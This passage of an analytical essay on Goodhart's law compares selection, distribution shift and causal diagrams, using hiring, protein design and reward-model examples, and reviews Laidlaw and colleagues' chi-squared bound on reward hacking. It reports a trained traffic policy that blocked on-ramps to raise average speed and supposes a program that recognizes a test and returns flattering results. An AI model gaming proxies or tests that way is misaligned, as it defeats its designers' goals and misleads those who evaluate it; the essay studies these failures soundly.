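Restrictions like these can also exclude good designs, because extrapolation sometimes works. *Design-Bench* (2022) explains that a search can beat the best design in its dataset by exploiting compositional structure, in which parts contribute to the value of the whole. Suppose one mutation adds 2 units of brightness to a protein and another adds 3. If the effects add up, a protein with both will gain 5 units. This double mutant is outside the support of a dataset of single mutants, even though the dataset includes both mutations. Fannjiang and Listgarten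 cite evidence that such single-site effects dominate in proteins and that interactions between sites are sparse. However, measurements of single mutants can't show whether these two mutations interfere with each other.

### Where picking turns into design

If no sequence is more than M times as likely to come from the design algorithm as from the training distribution, the engineer could get the same designs by selection alone. She would draw sequences from the training distribution and keep each with a probability equal to its density ratio divided by M, which keeps one in M on average. Fannjiang and colleagues obtained their virus designs by this kind of sampling, from 990,000 measured sequences. They could keep several thousand at the weakest setting but fewer than ten at the strongest.

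Design with a bounded density ratio is therefore equivalent to picking from a large enough pool. The engineer could collect that pool if M is 100 but not if M is 10³⁰, even though the designs are still within the support. If the density ratio has no bound, no pool is large enough for this procedure to reproduce the designs.

A search can cross this boundary through a series of ordinary selections. Fannjiang and Listgarten describe a simple design algorithm that starts from one protein, compares the predictions for all its single mutants, moves to the best one and repeats. Each step is a choice from a finite pool, but the chosen mutant determines the next pool. For a protein of 200 amino acids, each step compares 3,800 mutants, since each site can change to any of 19 other amino acids. After ten steps, the algorithm has compared 38,000 sequences and usually reached one of the roughly 10²⁹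 sequences that differ from the original at ten sites.

We can see how far this moves the candidates by using a single trait that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the engineer picks the highest of 500 candidates from the original population, its trait will average about 3.0. If she instead runs five rounds of 100, centering each new round on the previous winner, the fifth winner will average about 12.5. The original population would produce a candidate that extreme less than once in 10³⁵ draws. The relation between trait and value that she learned from the original population may not hold that far out.

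Measuring the candidates in each round makes this much safer. In the example, each round would extrapolate about 2.5 standard deviations beyond the latest measurements instead of 12.5 beyond the first ones. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* describes updating the model with new measurements between rounds, and reports that many engineers then take the sequences with the highest predictions.

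Each round still selects on noise, so an engineer who adds up the measured gains from all the rounds will overestimate the total improvement, as with A/B tests. But the latest winner's measurement is too high only by that round's error, because the protein inherited its ancestors' true brightness, not their measurement errors.

However, the accumulated data no longer come from a single distribution, because each round's candidates depend on all the earlier results. The 2022 method covers only one step of this feedback. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory to repeated rounds, in which the shifts can accumulate. Choi also intends the certified designs to be the starting point for another round of experiments, but leaves updating the certificates after each round to future work.

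## Does distribution shift unify the variants of Goodhart's law?

A protein search that moves far from the proteins already measured clearly involves a distribution shift, while the executive's choice among ten projects involves one only in a loose sense. Some people have nevertheless suggested that Goodhart's law is mostly about distribution shift.

### Who claims what

In a 2019 comment on *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, a reader named Maxwell wrote, "I think Goodhart's law is largely about distributional shift". Maxwell was defending a design for an AI system more than a theory of Goodhart's law. The system, unsure what people want, would mostly choose "on-distribution" plans, similar to ones people had already given it feedback on, because these would rate well under every plausible reading of that feedback. It would ask before trying anything stranger. Demski replied that there are far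 more unfamiliar plans than familiar ones, and that their ratings vary more from one reading to another. A hard search for the highest expected value would therefore tend to end at an unfamiliar plan that rated very high under most readings and very low under a few.

Demski did accept Maxwell's narrower suggestion that extremal Goodhart is essentially distributional shift, though with a possible small distinction, calling it "distributional shift brought about by the fact that the AI is optimizing hard". But Demski treated regressional Goodhart as a matter of calibration and adversarial Goodhart as a matter of game theory, and set causal Goodhart aside. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write that the four forms "work in very different ways", and compare the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation.

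Later papers mostly make the claim about reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) says that reward hacking "can be viewed as distribution shift", but in a discussion of rewards learned from people's comparisons of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it first as a decision made with a wrong model, and adds the change in the distribution of answers as a further complication. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) agrees that optimization pushes a system into regions where its evaluator had little data, but its own unifying idea is compression. A reward reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score.

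None of these works says that all four variants are distribution shifts. The claim is still worth testing, because if it were true, one set of tools might work for all four variants.

### Seven choices compared

The table compares the seven choices from the executive's projects to the engineer's proteins:

| Choice | Does the distribution of U change? | Does V given U change? | Does the choice leave the support? | What corrects it |
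|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten independent projects | Yes | No | No | Shrink the estimates, or make second ones |
| Winning an auction | Yes | Yes, given the winner's estimate alone; no, given everyone's | No | Estimate the value given a win |
| Launching tested changes | Yes | Not after one test each; yes if the firm repeats tests and discards failures | No | Shrink using past tests, or test again |
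| Matching new images to ImageNet | Yes | Not among the Flickr candidates, but they differed from ImageNet | No | Ask new workers, or model the noise |
| Best of n answers | Yes | No | No, but the ratings run out | Rate some winners, or limit n |
| High scores that are mostly errors | Yes | No | No | Rank by expected V, and inspect the top scores |
| Designing a protein | Yes | It can, although V for a given sequence does not | Often | Measure new designs, or restrict the search |

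Only the first question has the same answer in every row. The right remedy also depends more on the other columns than on the first. For example, shrinkage works when the distribution of V given U is stable and the chooser knows it, but the bidder needs to condition on winning and the engineer needs new measurements.

### Setting the score instead of selecting on it

All seven choices involve selection, so none is a pure example of causal Goodhart, in which the chooser changes U directly. Demski and Garrabrant's example is someone who tries to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a neighbour carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. If you pick a day when the neighbour has an umbrella, it will rain 79% of the time. If you pick a day at random and hand the neighbour an umbrella, it will rain only 30% of the time, because an umbrella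 you handed over isn't evidence of rain.

The hiring firm could make the same mistake. Among its applicants, people who score 135 are worth 117.5 on average. If the firm gives everyone last year's questions to practise on, every score might rise by 20 points without anyone's ability changing. The people who now score 135 would otherwise have scored 115, so they are worth only 107.5 on average. The applicants are the same people, but the distribution of V given U has changed. The firm can't discover this from its selection rule, but it could coach a random half of its applicants and see whether they do the job any better than the rest.

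Gao and colleagues call causal Goodhart a generalization of regressional Goodhart. In their example, a proxy rewards length because informative answers tend to be longer. This is causal Goodhart if a language model learns to pad its answers. Best-of-n sampling can't add padding because it only selects among ordinary answers. If average quality rises with length across the whole range, picking the longest answer still improves quality. The same flawed reward model can therefore produce regressional Goodhart when engineers use it to select answers and causal Goodhart when they use it to train the model that writes them.

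A commenter on Demski's post suggested combining several proxies, since a change that causes the goal should raise most of them, while a trick may raise only one. For instance, coaching would raise applicants' scores on the firm's test but not their performance on a sample of real work. Demski replied that combining proxies needs further assumptions, because the optimizer may sacrifice one measure entirely, as with Armstrong's mixture of possible goals.

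### When applicants learn the rule

In adversarial Goodhart, somebody else changes the score. During the trial year the firm hired every applicant, so nobody had a reason to cheat. Suppose that once there is only one vacancy, one applicant in 20 buys the answers and gains 40 points. Just over half of the people who score 135 are then cheats, and the average V at that score falls from 117.5 to about 107.

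The trial year could not have revealed this problem, because the firm's use of the test created it. Demski and Garrabrant warn that adversaries will not want to manipulate a measure until the testing is over. The firm could check the scores again now that a job depends on them, but the applicants may then find another trick. Demski expects a solution to involve randomization, as in games where a predictable player loses. If the firm chooses at random among five versions of the test, a stolen answer sheet for one version is useful only one time in five.

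The distribution of V given U doesn't always change in adversarial Goodhart. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a rich enough search space will contain candidates that follow adversarial strategies. Suppose a pool of computer programs already includes one that recognizes the test and returns flattering results. Selection changes neither its score nor its value, so statistically it is like the item whose faulty score was 10.

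### If any change counts as a shift

If any difference between the distributions before and after the choice is a shift, all four variants qualify, but so does every successful choice.

Suppose the firm could use any of three tests to hire the top scorer out of 100 applicants: one that measures ability perfectly, the ordinary test, or one that is pure luck. Under all three, applicants at a given percentile of the scores become more or less common among hires by the same factor, so the KL divergence is 3.6 nats each time. But the hires are worth 125, 118 and 100 on average, respectively. We therefore can't tell from the size of the shift how well the choice turned out.

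Distribution shift could be necessary for Goodhart's law even if it isn't sufficient. It is necessary in the firm's case, because the firm would not be disappointed on average if it hired at random. But the claim has to specify which distribution shifts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, and a model that overfits one set of images will do worse than expected on new images from the same source. The distribution of images is unchanged in that case, but the distribution of models has shifted because the researchers kept the ones that fit the first set.

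*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) has this difficulty in its discussion of AI benchmarks. It links Goodhart's law to the fact that a fixed test can't show how a model will perform after a shift, and calls leaked test questions an extreme case. But a model that has memorized the leaked questions would also do worse on fresh questions from the same source, even though the distribution of questions hasn't shifted.

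### If only a change in V given U counts

A stricter definition counts only conditional shifts. It covers the coached applicants, the cheats and the firm that retests each idea until it passes. It leaves out the executive's projects, the original hiring problem and best-of-n, and so leaves out ordinary regressional Goodhart.

This definition also leaves out some cases of extremal Goodhart, including Garrabrant's example of points inside a circle, so Demski's narrower claim fails under it. The claim makes more sense if it is about what the chooser has checked, as the comparison with extrapolation suggests.

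Conditional shifts can also be good news, as when the manager's interviews improved the choice among applicants with the same score.

### A guarantee that weakens with selection

The claim is more informative if it is about guarantees. A guarantee here is a limit on how large the average error can be after the distribution changes, for a proxy whose errors have been checked on the base distribution.

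Write P for the base distribution, Q for the distribution after the choice, and w for the density ratio of Q to P. Let e = U − V be the error, with mean m and standard deviation σ under P. Averaging over Q is the same as averaging over P with weights w, and w averages 1 under P, so

E_Q[e] − m = E_P[(w − 1)(e − m)].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

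E_Q[e] − m ≤ σ√χ², where χ² = E_P[(w − 1)²].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the mean squared density ratio minus one. It is zero if selection leaves the distribution unchanged, and it grows as selection concentrates on cases that used to be rare. The bound also contains σ, so it distinguishes good tests from bad ones, which the broad definition does not. If the test is perfect, σ is zero and no amount of selection can cause disappointment.

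For the best of 100 applicants, the bound is about 70 points, nearly the same as Huang and colleagues' similar bound. Because the firm selects by score alone, only the part of the error that the score predicts can affect the average. That part has a standard deviation of 7.1 instead of 10, which lowers the bound to 50. Knowing that V given U is stable therefore lowers the bound even when the distribution of U has moved a long way.

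The bound of σ√χ² also holds when the firm coaches its applicants, if P and Q are joint distributions of ability and luck. If coaching adds 20 points to everyone's luck, the bound is 73 points and the actual change is 20. The same inequality therefore covers a case of regressional Goodhart and a case of causal Goodhart.

Demski and Garrabrant give a cruder guarantee of the same kind for a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution, as Sriraman and Block's rule for best-of-n does. If the average overestimate under that distribution is at most c, the average after selection is at most c/f, because in the worst case all of the overestimation was in the top fraction. For the firm's top 1%, this bound is about 800 points if c is the average size of an error, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is about 100 and the true figure is 19. Unlike the Cauchy–Schwarz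 bound, the cruder guarantee doesn't require the errors to have a finite variance.

### When a correlated reward makes things worse

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a bound like this to define and prevent reward hacking. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a base policy represents ordinary behaviour. They require a proxy reward to have a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy does.

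One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary drivers, commutes tend to be shorter when average speed is higher. A policy trained to maximize average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage never got on.

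This definition excludes much of what people call Goodhart's law. The firm's hire is worth 118, which is less than the score suggested but more than the average applicant, so the test hasn't been hacked. Even the faulty scores don't count as hacked, since the best of 5,000 items is still worth very slightly more than a random one. The protein engineer's straight line does count, because it led her to a point worth 0 when her measured points averaged 0.39, despite its correlation of 0.99 with the true values. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition and notes that it is less strict than an earlier one by Skalse and colleagues. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, only a rescaled copy of the true reward is safe under that earlier definition.

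Their theorem gives a minimum for the true reward. Let u and v be the proxy and true rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The difference u − rv then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound

E_Q[u] − r E_Q[v] ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²).

Rearranging gives the theorem:

E_Q[v] ≥ (1/r) × (E_Q[u] − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

The true reward must improve if the proxy has gained more than the penalty on the right. For the firm's test, r is 0.71, and the results are:

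| Applicants | Lowest average V the theorem allows | Actual average V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 104 |
| 4 | 103 | 107 |
| 12 | 100 | 112 |
| 100 | 65 | 118 |

The theorem guarantees some improvement up to the best of 12. Beyond that it guarantees nothing, although the hires keep getting better.

In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues turn the theorem into a training method, which maximizes the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². They measure χ² on the occupancy measure, meaning how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Developers of chatbots usually penalize the KL divergence between the policies' actions instead. The table gives the true reward from both methods in their five test environments:

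| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

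Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the base policy. The choice of distribution matters in the insulin example because a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose gradually drifted far outside the healthy range. For the chatbot, each prompt is a separate decision, so the two distributions are equivalent and only the choice of divergence differs.

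These results make all the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who could see only the proxy could not have identified that strength. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a range of strengths, and the χ² and occupancy penalties tended to work at more of them.

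### What the bound leaves out

The theorem uses only a correlation and a divergence, so its bound must cover the worst way in which selection and error could coincide. With the faulty scores, this worst case almost happens. For the highest-scoring of 5,000 items, the theorem's lower bound on average V is −0.03, and the actual average is 0.02. With normal noise and the same correlation, the bound is −12 and the actual average is 3.5. The theorem gives a reason for caution in both cases, and only knowledge of the errors can show that caution is unnecessary with normal noise.

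The bound is also uninformative outside the support, where χ² is infinite. This is a serious gap for the shift view, because moving outside the data is the most obvious kind of shift. The bound is the same for the engineer's failed extrapolation as for a successful one. If the errors have infinite variance, the bound is uninformative even inside the support.

The firm also can't tell from a bound alone which remedy will work. Its selection and its coaching produced nearly the same number, 70 and 73 points, but shrinkage corrects only the problem caused by selection. The firm can calculate χ² in advance for its own selection rule, but not for cheats whose methods it doesn't know. On this reading, distribution shift provides a common way to bound the damage from several variants of Goodhart's law, but doesn't show that they have a common cause.

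### Mistaken causal diagrams

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* presents a colleague's competing proposal that all Goodhart problems come from the chooser misunderstanding how the intervention, the goal and the proxy affect one another. In the basic diagram, the intervention affects the goal, and the goal affects the proxy.

A chooser can be wrong about which things in the diagram affect which (structure), by how much (function), or how the random influences vary (randomness). These errors can arise because the chooser learned something false, the world has changed since, or the intervention itself disrupted the relationship.

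Many of the earlier mistakes fit this scheme. Carrying an umbrella to make it rain is an error of structure. The engineer's straight line is an error of function, as is extremal Goodhart in Mateusz's classification. A firm that assumes normal effects when a few are huge is wrong about randomness. If that assumption was wrong from the start, the firm learned something false, and if its product has since matured, the world changed. A prior that nobody checked fit the shift view poorly, but here it counts as a false belief. Distribution shift in the everyday sense is only one of the three ways to be wrong.

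Mateusz classifies adversarial Goodhart under changes in the world since the chooser learned about it. The cheating applicants could equally be classified under interventions that upset the relationship, since they cheated because the firm began to use the test.

Regressional Goodhart fits this account less well. According to Mateusz, it occurs when the intervention affects the proxy directly as well as through the goal, and this direct connection is what Garrabrant called noise. Mateusz argues that random influences in a causal diagram are by definition unaffected by anything else, so selection couldn't act on them. This is partly right, because when the firm chooses a person, it also chooses that person's luck on the day. But the firm can know all of this and still be disappointed. It may correctly believe that ability and luck both affect scores, and that each has a standard deviation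 of 10. If it then reads a score of 135 as a forecast of 135, it has drawn a wrong inference from a correct diagram. Mateusz allows for errors of inference, but they are different from an arrow missing from the diagram.

Treating luck as a direct connection also hides a difference that the firm could observe by testing its hires again. Among hires who first scored 135, the uncoached will average 117.5 on the second test, while the coached will average 127.5 because they keep the 20 points they gained from coaching.

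Mateusz's definition of a Goodhart failure causes a further problem. It requires that the chooser, on learning of the disappointment, should see that a different intervention would have been better. The hiring firm picked the right person and was wrong only about the forecast, so the most familiar form of regressional Goodhart doesn't count as a failure. Other forms do count, such as an example from Demski and Garrabrant in which the goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is always 10 too high or too low, with even odds. An option that scores −8 is then almost certainly worth 2, while one that scores 10.5 is almost certainly worth 0.5, so someone who picked the higher score would have good reason to regret it.

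The diagrams can be too broad in the same way as the broad definition of shift. Mateusz's examples of errors of function include the old belief that planets move in circles, which was wrong, but nobody was optimizing a proxy. If every false belief about causes and effects qualifies, it is unsurprising that Goodhart's law does too.

The two proposals are useful for different purposes. If the firm wants to raise scores by coaching, it needs a causal diagram, because a density ratio calculated from the trial year can't show that coaching leaves ability unchanged. If it wants to know how far to trust a forecast for someone who scores 135, it needs evidence about people with such scores as well as a correct diagram. Neither proposal explains regressional Goodhart better than the older account, in which the firm confuses the average score at a given ability with the average ability at a given score.
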